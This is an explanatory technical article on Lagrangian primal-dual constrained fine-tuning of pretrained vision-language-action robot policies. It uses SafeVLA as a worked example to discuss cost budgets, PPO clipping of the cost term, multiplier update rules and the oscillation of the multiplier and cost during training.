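# Lagrangian primal-dual fine-tuning of large pretrained robot action policies

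## What problem does constrained fine-tuning solve?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot actions. Given a picture of a table and the words "put the red block in the bowl", it computes the arm's next small movement, and it repeats this for each new picture until the attempt ends. Constrained fine-tuning further trains a VLA that has already learned its tasks. It aims to improve the VLA's performance on them while keeping the average number of unsafe events, such as collisions, under a limit the designer chooses. The usual method puts a weight on unsafe events, then raises it during training while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it while the robot stays below.

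### What imitation leaves out

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes three parts that current VLAs share. A visual encoder turns each image into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into commands for the robot. Developers first train the encoder and the language model on image-text pairs and web text to give them general knowledge of objects and words. Then they fine-tune the network on recordings of robots doing tasks, often under human control. One collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot.

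This second stage is imitation learning, which trains the network to assign a higher probability to the action the demonstrator took at each recorded step. Training minimizes the average of −Σ log π(aₜ | o, l), where the policy π gives each possible action its probability, aₜ is the demonstrator's action at step t, o is what the robot has observed so far, and l is the instruction. The sum has no term for collisions, so a demonstration that brushes a vase on the way to the bowl counts as much as a clean one. A situation that no demonstrator met contributes nothing. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) also concludes that imitation reproduces the behaviour in its dataset and does not enforce safety when the robot runs. Dangerous situations are often rare, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* that robot datasets often underrepresent rare cases.

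In *VLA-Stem* (2026), a VLA trained on 50 demonstrations per task controlled a real arm. With static or moving obstacles in the scene, it collided in 73–100% of trials, though these figures are rough because each condition had only 15 trials. It also finished the task in at most 20% of trials, so the success rate alone would have shown that something was wrong. But unsafe behavior often doesn't show up in the success rate. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) covers fifteen tabletop policies with mean success above 90%, and 18–28% of their episodes were still unsafe. On a kitchen benchmark, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

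More demonstrations reduce collisions somewhat. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), going from 50 to 500 demonstrations per task cut the collision rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open VLA, from 20.0% to 11.7%. Demonstrations without obstacles improved task performance but left collision rates high.

Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with trial and error. The robot acts, a program scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score measures only task success, training discourages collisions only when they interfere with the task. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) measured both kinds of policy on simulated fetching tasks. An imitation-trained policy finished 14% of episodes and averaged about 14 recorded violations per episode. FLaRe, which fine-tunes by reinforcement learning for task success alone, finished 60.5% and averaged about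 43. Some of the rise may come from more movement, since a robot that gets further into a job probably has more chances to hit things, but the reward also did not directly penalize violations.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The reward is a number that the environment supplies at each step, for instance 1 when the robot grasps the right object and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Some formulas multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes.

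The value function gives the average return from a situation if the robot follows its current policy. *Part 1* of OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial defines an action's advantage as the amount by which taking that action first changes this average. Suppose a robot in a kitchen doorway has an average return of 0.6, which rises to 0.8 if it first turns left. Turning left then has an advantage of 0.2.

The policy gradient is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises the expected return fastest. Training estimates it from the robot's most recent episodes. For each step, the algorithm computes the parameter change that would make the chosen action more likely and multiplies it by the advantage. It then averages the results, so actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. This requires no model of the physics because, as the derivation in OpenAI's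 *Part 3* shows, the environment does not depend on the network's parameters, so its terms drop out of the derivative. Training can therefore use a simulator's collision count without differentiating it.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one policy differs from another. To compute it, one divides the first policy's probability for each action by the second's, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over actions drawn from the first policy. The divergence is zero when the policies agree. If a pretrained policy turns left half the time and right otherwise, and its fine-tuned successor turns left nine times in ten, the divergence of the successor from the original is 0.37. The divergence of the original from the successor is 0.51, so the order of the policies matters.

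### The constrained problem

Safety enters as a second number. At each step the environment records a cost cₜ next to the reward, typically 1 if something unsafe happened and 0 if not. The designer picks a budget d, the highest expected cost per episode that the constraint allows. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem of this form:

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return of the policy π, and C(π) = E[Σ cₜ] is its expected total cost per episode. Both are averages over the episodes the policy would produce. A designer who wants to limit broken objects and collisions separately can define two costs, each with its own budget.

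The meaning of one unit of cost depends on how the designer counts it. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei assigned a cost of 1 to every step with an unsafe interaction and allowed a total of 25 per 1,000-step episode. A robot that leans on a pillar for 25 steps therefore reaches the limit in a single accident. If costs are discounted, a late collision counts for less than 1. Zhang and colleagues write the SafeVLA constraint with a discount, but they set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's measured total cost at the end of its training, or about 2.3 per episode on the object-search task.

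The standard way to solve a CMDP folds the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight that cannot go below zero. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the solution as a minimum over λ of the maximum over π. Minimizing over λ enforces the budget d. If a policy's cost exceeds d, increasing λ lowers L without limit, so the optimization can never settle on that policy. If the cost is below d, L is smallest at λ = 0, where only the reward counts.

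The term λd does not depend on the policy, so the best policy at a fixed λ is the one with the highest J(π) − λC(π). Zhang and colleagues therefore write their objective without the budget. The rule that adjusts λ must still include the budget, because otherwise λ would keep rising as long as any cost remained.

### A price on cost

The multiplier λ is the amount subtracted from the objective for each unit of expected cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement accompanying the work by Ray and colleagues, uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and owes a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training, and reckless driving can still be the best policy if trips pay well enough. In the constrained version, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car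 meets that rate.

Ray and colleagues explain that a penalty set by hand tends to go wrong because nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A designer with enough computing power could train with ten different penalties and keep the best policy, but even that policy can miss the target level of safety.

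A hypothetical robot can clear a table in two ways. Hurrying earns a return of 10 and causes 4 collisions per episode, while going slowly earns 6 and causes none. The limit is an average of 1 collision per episode. If the fixed penalty per collision is below 1, the robot does best by always hurrying, which exceeds the limit, and if it is above 1, the robot does best by always going slowly. The best policy within the limit hurries in one episode out of four, for an average return of 7 and an average of 1 collision. At a penalty of exactly 1, this mixture ties with always hurrying and always going slowly, so no fixed penalty singles it out. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that meeting a constraint exactly sometimes requires a randomized policy.

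In the table-clearing example, maximizing the Lagrangian over policies and then minimizing over λ also gives 7, so there is no gap between this value and the constrained optimum. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that the same holds, under technical conditions, for problems with a countable set of states. His result does not automatically apply to a large neural network that improves by small, noisy steps.

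At the solution, the multiplier λ and the robot's cost satisfy a condition called complementary slackness. Either the robot uses its whole budget and λ takes the value that keeps it there, or the robot stays under budget and λ is zero. With a budget of 5, the table-clearing robot could hurry every time, so λ would fall to 0 and the constraint would have no effect. A multiplier well above zero while the cost is far below the budget is therefore a sign that training has not converged.

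A budget is easier to debate than a penalty, because a number of collisions per episode has a clear meaning, while the meaning of a 0.3 penalty depends on the scale of the reward. Zhang and colleagues also report that none of the fixed penalties that met their budget matched the success rate of the adjustable multiplier. But a limit stated in events can still be set at the wrong level. Their 20% limit depends on how unsafe FLaRe was, not on what a household would tolerate.

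The designer must still define the cost function. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They answer that developers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that a rule against striking people will transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. That seems plausible for collisions, but less so for rules that depend on the job, such as which objects the robot may move.

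### What the budget promises

The constraint bounds only an average over episodes. The table-clearing robot meets its budget of 1 even though a quarter of its episodes have four collisions and the rest have none. Ninety-nine episodes without collisions and one with a hundred would also meet it. The average is taken over the rooms, starting positions and instructions used in training, so the robot may exceed the budget in a different kind of room. And if every violation counts as 1, bumping a door frame counts as much as knocking a knife off a table.

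Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints, including limits on the probability that an episode's total cost passes some level, on the average cost over the worst share of episodes, and on the cost in each state separately. In practice, the plain average is the most common choice, partly because it is easier to train. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which applied the method to chatbots, started with the constraint that every response to every prompt be harmless. It then replaced this with a constraint on the average, because reinforcement learning could not readily guarantee the original, and added an adjustable constant to control how often harmful responses occur.

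The constraint also does not protect people during training. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) states that a Lagrangian algorithm of this type ensures safety only once it converges. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods with neither a model of the environment nor a memory of past data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Zhang and colleagues trained in a simulator, where collisions harm nobody.

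### From Altman to SafeVLA

The mathematics predates deep learning. Routledge, the publisher of Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs, describes it as being about a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, small losses and high throughput. In 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements for trial-and-error learning. They combined the Lagrangian with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. Across 18 simulated tasks, Lagrangian PPO's average excess over the budget was 2.6% of plain PPO's, and its return was 24% of plain PPO's. Small networks trained from scratch could thus roughly keep to a budget, but they performed much worse at the tasks.

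Dai and colleagues extended the method to a pretrained model in 2023. They started from Alpaca-7B, a language model that could already hold a conversation, and had people rank its answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, and the multiplier balanced the two during fine-tuning. Several of the same Peking University researchers then worked on SafeVLA, which applied the approach to robot policies in 2025. In SafeVLA, a simulator detects violations directly, so no model has to learn the cost from human judgements.

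The more recent *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the Lagrangian but trains the policy on experience from a video world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show next. It replaces PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each trajectory against others from the same starting point and so needs no learned value function.

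## What happens in one training step of Lagrangian PPO?

Lagrangian PPO repeats one cycle thousands of times. The robot acts in a simulator, and the algorithm estimates which actions helped the task and which led to unsafe events. It then changes the policy slightly and raises or lowers the multiplier. SafeVLA is a convenient worked example because Zhang and colleagues published both their formulas and their settings.

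### Collecting a batch

Zhang and colleagues run 32 simulated environments in parallel, four on each of eight GPUs. The current policy takes 128 steps in each environment, so one batch holds 4,096 steps. For every step, the program stores the robot's observation, its action, the probability the policy gave that action, the reward and the cost. Training on the object-search task lasts 15 million steps, or about 3,660 batches.

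A batch records what happens under the policy that collected it, so it quickly becomes outdated as training changes that policy. SafeVLA makes four passes over each batch and then collects a new one.

Some unsafe events unfold over several steps. Zhang and colleagues assign the cost of a collision in a tight corner to the step on which it happens. In a "blind spot" collision, the robot hits something it saw earlier but no longer has in view. They assign the whole cost of 1 for a blind spot collision to the last step of the sequence, although the actual mistake may have come much earlier.

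### Two advantages for each action

The algorithm now needs two advantages for every action, one for reward and one for cost. A positive cost advantage means that the action led to more cost than the policy incurs on average from that situation, so training should make the action less likely.

Two value functions supply the averages, one predicting the remaining reward and the other the remaining cost. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the open-source library that Zhang and colleagues used in training, lists a separate update for each. Separate functions stay valid when the multiplier changes, so the algorithm can combine their predictions using the current multiplier. A single function that predicted reward minus multiplier times cost would become wrong whenever the multiplier changed.

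The usual formula is generalized advantage estimation, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* gives for reward. For cost it reads:

δₜ = cₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + (γκ) δₜ₊₁ + (γκ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Here V(sₜ) is the predicted remaining cost at step t, and δₜ is the surprise, or how much worse things turned out than predicted. The advantage adds up the surprises from step t onward, giving later ones less weight. The decay factor κ is usually written λ, but it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. SafeVLA sets γ to 0.99 and κ to 0.95, so a surprise 11 steps later counts about half as much as an immediate one.

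Suppose the predicted cost is 0.2 while a robot crosses a room, then jumps to 0.9 when the robot turns towards a door frame. The surprise at that turn is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.2, or about 0.7. When the robot then hits the frame and the prediction drops back to 0.2, the surprise is 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.9, or about 0.3. Most of the blame falls on the turn, where the robot could still have avoided the collision. An untrained cost value function would put nearly all the blame on the last step. This matters for the blind-spot rule, because the cost is recorded late and the value function has to link it to the earlier actions that caused it.

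### The clipped loss

PPO measures how far an action's probability has moved with the ratio ρ, the probability under the new policy divided by the probability under the policy that collected the batch. The ratio starts at 1. For reward, PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the reward advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. SafeVLA sets ε to 0.1, so the range runs from 0.9 to 1.1.

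Without the clip, the objective would be the average of ρA. RHIT CSSE's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) Demo*, a teaching page, explains that this estimate holds only while the new policy stays close to the old one. If an action has a large positive advantage, such as cutting a corner to save time, the optimizer can keep raising its probability long after the data no longer support the change, and the robot might end up cutting every corner.

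Taking the minimum makes the clip one-sided, so PPO stops pushing a change that has gone far enough in the intended direction but still corrects one that has gone the wrong way. If a good action's ratio rises above 1.1, the clipped term is smaller. That term no longer depends on the policy, so training stops pushing the action's probability up. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, the unclipped term is smaller, and training keeps pushing the probability back up. For a bad action, the directions reverse.

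The clip has no effect at the first gradient step, where every ratio is 1, but it starts to matter later in the four passes. It doesn't guarantee that ratios stay in the range, because all actions share one network and a change for one situation can shift the probabilities in another. In SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues also keep the policy's learning rate at 0.00002 and scale down any gradient whose norm exceeds 0.5. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another library for constrained reinforcement learning, gives a policy learning rate of 0.0003 and a clip range of 0.2 for small networks trained from scratch. SafeVLA's learning rate is a fifteenth of that, presumably because a bad update can do more harm to a pretrained policy.

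The cost has a matching term. If R is the clipped reward term and K the cost term, both averaged over the batch, SafeVLA minimizes

(−R + λK) / (1 + λ)

### Why divide by one plus the multiplier?

The division gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. At a multiplier of 3, cost has 75% of the weight and reward 25%. Without the division, cost would have a weight of 3 and reward a weight of 1, so the gradient could be several times longer and the policy updates could be much larger just when the policy was exceeding its cost budget.

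Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best at a given multiplier, but it slows task learning when the multiplier is high. At a multiplier of 3, for example, the reward term has a quarter of its original weight in the policy update. A multiplier that stays high for long can therefore hold back task learning even in situations where nothing is at risk.

These weights apply to two loss terms that may differ in scale. If typical reward advantages are ten times as large as cost advantages, reward still has most of the influence even with a 75% weight on cost. OmniSafe has settings that standardize each kind of advantage before mixing them, which makes the weights easier to interpret.

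### Updating the multiplier

The last step compares the measured cost with the budget:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (measured cost − budget))

SafeVLA starts λ at 0.001 and sets the multiplier's learning rate α to 0.035. Cost initially has a weight of 0.1%, so the first policy update trains almost entirely on the task. OmniSafe's guide warns that a large starting value or learning rate can leave the robot with little reward, while small ones can let it violate the constraint. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) also stresses how much the outcome depends on the multiplier's value. A low starting value is acceptable for SafeVLA because it trains in a simulator.

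The budget for object search is 2.32. If a policy's measured cost is 11.60, the same as FLaRe's, one update adds 0.035 × (11.60 − 2.32), or about 0.325, to the multiplier. After ten updates at that cost, the multiplier is about 3.25 and cost has 76% of the weight in the objective. Ten updates take about 41,000 steps, or 0.3% of the training run, so under this rule the objective shifts from almost entirely task performance to mostly safety very early.

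That calculation uses the published formula as written, but the software may work differently. OmniSafe updates the multiplier with whichever standard optimizer the user selects. SafePO uses Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, with the same starting multiplier and learning rate as SafeVLA. Under Adam, a steady violation raises the multiplier by about 0.035 per update, whether the excess is 9 collisions or 1. After ten updates the multiplier would be about 0.35, which puts 26% of the weight on cost, and it would take about 93 updates to reach 3.25.

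| Rule for the multiplier | Gain per update at a cost of 11.60 | Multiplier after ten updates | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 0.325 | 3.25 | 76% |
| Adam at the same learning rate | 0.035 | 0.35 | 26% |

Zhang and colleagues report that the cost usually fell below its limit within about a million steps, or roughly 240 updates. Either rule could produce that result, so we can't tell from the curve which one they used. The difference matters to anyone who copies the 0.035, because with that value the multiplier rises about nine times faster under one rule than under the other.

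The maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, which would reward collisions. SafeVLA's objective requires a non-negative multiplier, but its printed update rule omits the maximum, probably as shorthand. Taken literally, that rule would let λ go negative whenever the robot stayed under budget for long enough. At a cost of 1.85, SafeVLA's test result on object search, λ would fall by about 0.016 per update. Starting from zero, it would reach −1 after about 61 updates, and the division by 1 + λ would fail. OmniSafe's code resets any negative value to zero and also accepts an upper limit.

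The multiplier and policy updates also measure cost slightly differently. OmniSafe updates the multiplier using the average cost per episode, where every collision counts as 1. The policy update uses discounted advantages, so at γ = 0.99 a collision 100 steps ahead counts as about 0.37. If most collisions happen late in long episodes, the multiplier has to rise further to get the same change in behaviour.

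Implementations also differ in the order of the last two steps. OmniSafe's code updates the multiplier before the policy, so a new cost measurement affects the policy update for the same batch. In Zhang and colleagues' equations, the policy update uses the old multiplier, so the new one first affects the policy update for the next batch. A one-batch delay is small compared with thousands of updates, but such delays contribute to oscillation.

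### One multiplier for five kinds of accident

SafeVLA counts five kinds of unsafe event: collisions in corners, blind-spot collisions, damage to fragile objects near the target, knocking over precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues give each kind its own multiplier and budget, but in the appendix they add the five costs together at every step and use one multiplier and one budget. The training command in their repository also takes a single cost limit, which their example sets to 2.31964, exactly 20% of FLaRe's total cost. The published runs therefore seem to have used the single-multiplier version.

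A single budget limits only the total cost, so a policy can offset one more contact with a stove by bumping into one fewer corner. Zhang and colleagues break down FLaRe's cost by type, and corners and blind spots make up 96% of it. The other three types total 0.49 per episode, far below the budget of 2.32, so a policy could meet the budget without becoming any safer around stoves, knives or glassware.

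Something like this may have happened with dangerous equipment. Its cost rose from 0.020 per episode with FLaRe to 0.065 with SafeVLA, while the total cost fell from 12.01 to 1.77. Zhang and colleagues describe substantial reductions in every category, which is true relative to the pretrained policy (0.218 on dangerous equipment) but not relative to FLaRe. Events this rare give noisy estimates, so the rise could be partly chance. Still, the multiplier could not respond to it, because it was updated using only the total cost.

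If each kind of event had its own multiplier, the multiplier for dangerous equipment would keep rising until that cost met its own budget. The loss would then contain a cost term for each kind of event, and the natural divisor would be one plus the sum of the multipliers. OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* describes a related algorithm with one multiplier per constraint.

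Rare costs are hard to measure. A 20% rule applied to FLaRe's dangerous-equipment cost would give a budget of 0.004, or one event in 250 episodes. At that rate, about 88% of batches with 32 finished episodes would contain no event, so the multiplier would drift down most of the time and jump after an occasional accident. It would also react slowly. At a cost of 0.065 and SafeVLA's learning rate, the published formula would add about 0.002 per update, so the multiplier would need around 470 updates to gain 1. A rare cost therefore needs a higher learning rate and an average over many batches. OmniSafe's guide lists multiple costs among the weak points of Lagrangian methods.

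A simpler remedy is to keep one multiplier and weight the events by severity. If touching a stove had a cost of 10 and bumping a corner a cost of 1, the policy would have to avoid ten bumps to offset one stove contact. Zhang and colleagues say that their framework allows such weights, but they chose a cost of 1 for every event because severity depends on the setting. Weights would penalize stove contacts more heavily but would not limit how many occur.

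### Clipping the cost in the wrong direction

The cost term also needs a clip, but it has to work in the opposite direction because training minimizes cost. Zhang and colleagues' appendix uses the same minimum for cost as for reward. With the signs in their loss, this removes the gradient where the update should continue and keeps it where the clip should stop the update.

An action such as turning towards the door frame might have a cost advantage of +1. If its ratio has risen to 1.3, the robot has become more likely to make the turn, and training should reverse that. The unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.1, so the minimum is 1.1. This is a constant, so the cost term has no gradient and doesn't make the turn less likely. If the ratio has fallen to 0.7, the robot already makes the turn much less often, and the clip should stop further change. But the minimum of 0.7 and 0.9 is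 0.7, which still depends on the policy, so training keeps lowering the probability without a limit.

Replacing the minimum with a maximum fixes both cases:

| Cost advantage | Ratio | Term with a minimum | Term with a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.1: no push | 1.3: pushes probability down |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7: keeps pushing down | 0.9: no push |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3: keeps pushing up | −1.1: no push |
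| −1 | 0.7 | −0.9: no push | −0.7: pushes probability up |

The first row is the most worrying for safety, especially for actions that help the task but also cause collisions. Once such an action's ratio exceeds 1.1, the reward term correctly stops raising its probability, but the cost term also stops lowering it because its clip applies in the wrong direction. Neither term then lowers the probability again during that batch. The next batch resets the ratio to 1, so the error doesn't last, but the policy has already moved further than the clip should have allowed.

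OmniSafe avoids the problem by mixing the advantages before clipping. It computes

A = (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

and passes the result to ordinary PPO, where OmniSafe applies a single clip with a minimum. At a multiplier of 1, an action with a cost advantage of +1 and no effect on the task has a mixed advantage of −0.5. At a ratio of 1.3 the minimum of −0.65 and −0.55 is the unclipped −0.65, so training pushes the probability down. At 0.7 the minimum of −0.35 and −0.45 is the clipped −0.45, and the push stops.

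A single clip and a separate maximum for cost behave alike when reward and cost favour the same change. They differ when an action is good for the task but bad for safety. Suppose the reward and cost advantages are both +1 and the multiplier is 0.5, so on balance the action is worth making more likely. At a ratio of 1.3, the single clip gives zero gradient. With separate clips, the reward term is constant but the cost term is still active, so training lowers the action's probability until the ratio reaches 1.1. At a ratio of 0.7, both versions raise the probability, but the gradient is twice as large with separate clips because the cost term is constant and no longer offsets part of the reward term. Separate clips therefore keep the policy closer to the one that collected the batch. The single clip is easier to reason about because it is ordinary PPO on reward minus the multiplier times cost.

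FSRL, another open-source library, takes a third approach by clipping the reward term but not the cost terms, of which there is one for each cost value function. At a ratio of 1.3, the cost term can therefore still correct a harmful change, but at 0.7, nothing in the cost term limits how much further the ratio falls. FSRL also has a target for the KL divergence of each update, 0.02 by default, which can separately limit how far the policy moves.

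The training run may not have used the formula in SafeVLA's appendix. Zhang and colleagues name OmniSafe as one of their two training frameworks, and OmniSafe's Lagrangian PPO clips the mixed advantage. If they reused that routine, the minimum in the appendix is only a mistake in the write-up. Their repository's instructions include the training command but not the loss, so they don't show which version was used.

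Even if the run did use the printed formula, the harm may have been small, because four passes at a learning rate of 0.00002 may leave few ratios outside the range of 0.9 to 1.1. Inside that range, the minimum and the maximum give the same result. Any clipping error also didn't prevent the training cost from falling below its limit and staying there. Someone implementing the method from the paper should still use a maximum for cost or clip the mixed advantage, because a higher learning rate or more passes over each batch would push ratios outside the range more often.

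## Why do the multiplier and the cost oscillate and overshoot?

Each multiplier update adds a fraction of the current violation to the old value. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, its value after t updates is

λₜ = λ₀ + α [(C₀ − d) + (C₁ − d) + … + (Cₜ₋₁ − d)]

where Cₖ is the measured cost at update k, d is the budget and α is the multiplier's learning rate. The multiplier is therefore a running total of past violations, and the latest measurement changes it only slightly. Engineers call this integral control. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, blame it for the method's slow reaction to changes in the policy.

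A heater can behave the same way if its controller turns the power up a little every minute the room is too cold and down a little every minute it is too warm. The power is highest when the room reaches the right temperature, so the room overheats.

### The quarter-cycle lag

The multiplier rises as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The penalty is then at its strongest and keeps pushing the cost down, which makes the robot needlessly cautious. The multiplier falls only while the cost is under budget, so it is lowest when the cost climbs back to the budget, and the penalty is then too weak to prevent another violation.

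In a steady oscillation, the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees). If a cycle takes 400 updates, the multiplier peaks 100 updates after the cost does. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recorded this pattern throughout the training of a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons while avoiding hazards. They identify the 90-degree shift as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

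### A spring with too little friction

The lag alone doesn't determine whether the swings die out. To find that out, Stooke and colleagues use an analysis by Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, which treats training as continuous motion. The problem is to minimize f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. For a robot, x would be the network's parameters, f the negative of the return, and g the cost minus the budget. The parameters move downhill on the Lagrangian while the multiplier accumulates the violation:

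x′ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ′ = αg

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls the system back towards the budget and gets stiffer as α grows. The middle term is the friction, which comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Platt and Barr proved that the system settles on the constraint if the variables stay bounded and A is positive definite, meaning that friction opposes motion in every direction. A robot's budget is an inequality, so the equation applies only while the multiplier is above zero.

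A one-variable example shows the size of the effect. Minimize a(x − 1)²/2 subject to x = 0, where x stands for the cost in excess of the budget. The objective is best at x = 1, so the task rewards a violation. The two equations become x′ = −a(x − 1) − λ and λ′ = αx, which combine into

x″ + a x′ + αx = 0

The damping ratio is a/(2√α), and the system overshoots when this is below 1. With a = 1 and α = 4, the ratio is 0.25. If x starts at 1 and the multiplier at 0, x falls past zero to about −0.44, an overshoot of 44%. The multiplier should end at 1, but it reaches 2.25 when x first crosses zero.

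The effect of the learning rate depends on where training starts. The table keeps a = 1 and compares a start at x = 1, far over budget, with a start at x = 0, exactly on budget. The multiplier starts at 0 in both cases.

| α | Damping ratio | Overshoot from x = 1 | Highest multiplier from x = 1 | Highest violation from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 44% | 2.25 | 0.36 |
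| 16 | 0.125 | 67% | 4.23 | 0.21 |

A faster multiplier responds to the violation earlier and keeps it smaller when training starts on budget, but it worsens the overshoot when training starts far over budget. It doesn't make the oscillations die out sooner in either case, because they shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−t/2) for all three values.

This may explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. Platt and Barr found that strengthening the constraint eventually makes the oscillations faster and convergence slower. Stooke and colleagues found that raising the multiplier's learning rate made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. Stooke's robots learned from scratch, so their cost probably grew as they learned to seek reward, and this resembles the start at x = 0. A pretrained robot policy that already collides often is closer to the start at x = 1, so a high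 learning rate may help it less.

Stooke and colleagues found that a high learning rate of 0.1 removed the cost oscillations on the button task, but the weight on cost jumped between its extremes during the first 500 updates, and the final return was lower than at a rate of 0.001.

Real training also happens in discrete steps, so the order of the updates matters. Suppose each update in the example with α = 4 covers 0.3 units of time. If the policy step uses the old multiplier and the multiplier step uses the old cost, as in SafeVLA's printed equations, the swings grow by about 3% per update. If the multiplier changes first and the policy step uses its new value, as in OmniSafe's code, the swings shrink by about 16% per update. With much smaller steps, the two orders behave almost alike, and SafeVLA's low policy learning rate suggests that its steps were small.

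### When the best policy flips

Oscillation can also occur because, as with the table-clearing robot, no single value of the multiplier λ makes the right policy the only best one. Suppose a robot can hurry, for a return of 1.0 and a cost of 10, or go carefully, for a return of 0.5 and a cost of 0, and the budget is 2. Hurrying scores 1.0 − 10λ and going carefully scores 0.5, so the highest-scoring policy switches from hurrying to going carefully as λ rises past 0.05. The best policy within the budget hurries in 20% of episodes, for an average cost of 2 and an average return of 0.6.

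With a multiplier learning rate of 0.001, λ rises by 0.008 on each update when the robot hurries and falls by 0.002 on each update when it is careful. If training always found the best policy immediately, the robot would hurry on about one update in five. Its cost would average 2, but on each update it would be either 10 or 0.

A network takes time to change its behaviour, which makes the swings much larger. Suppose it needs 100 updates to switch after the multiplier crosses 0.05. In that time the multiplier climbs to about 0.85, and the careful policy then needs about 400 updates to bring it back down. The robot therefore alternates between hurrying for about 110 updates and going carefully for about 500.

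*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a robot that had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. Choosing between moves by coin flip solves the task. But at almost every setting of the two multipliers, the best policy either stays in one region forever or avoids staying in either. At the one setting that allows the coin flip, every policy scores the same. In the paper's primal-dual run, one multiplier crossed its threshold after about 382,000 short episodes, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the temporary violation larger.

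A policy that can randomize doesn't avoid the problem. Let p be the probability that the robot hurries in an episode. The Lagrangian changes with p at the rate 0.5 − 10λ, whatever p is. If training moves p at that rate, the combined equation is

p″ + 100α(p − 0.2) = 0

This system behaves like the earlier spring, but without friction. In continuous time, the probability p oscillates around 0.2 forever, but in discrete steps that use the old multiplier, the oscillations grow until p reaches 0 or 1. Platt and Barr also saw undamped oscillations when they applied their basic method to a decoding problem with a linear objective.

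Every CMDP partly shares this structure, because expected return and expected cost are both linear in how often the robot takes each action in each situation. A neural network's parameters affect those frequencies in a complicated way, which may add or remove damping. The two-policy example therefore shows behavior that can occur but may not occur in every run.

The multiplier can also jump between extremes. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) hold the policy fixed and find the multiplier λ, between zero and some maximum, that minimizes λ(d − C), where d is the budget and C is the cost. This multiplier is zero if the cost is below the budget and the maximum if it is above. With a budget of 2, a rise in cost from 1.99 to 2.01 moves the multiplier from zero to the maximum. Control engineers call this a bang-bang response, and it occurs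 even when the cost is known exactly. Small multiplier updates replace the jump with a gradual change, but they make the multiplier lag behind the cost.

### Why the last checkpoint can miss the budget

The usual convergence guarantee for primal-dual training applies to a mixture of all the policies produced during the run, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. To use the mixture, a developer would save every policy and pick one at random for each episode. The budget then holds on average over the random choice, but any one policy may greatly exceed it.

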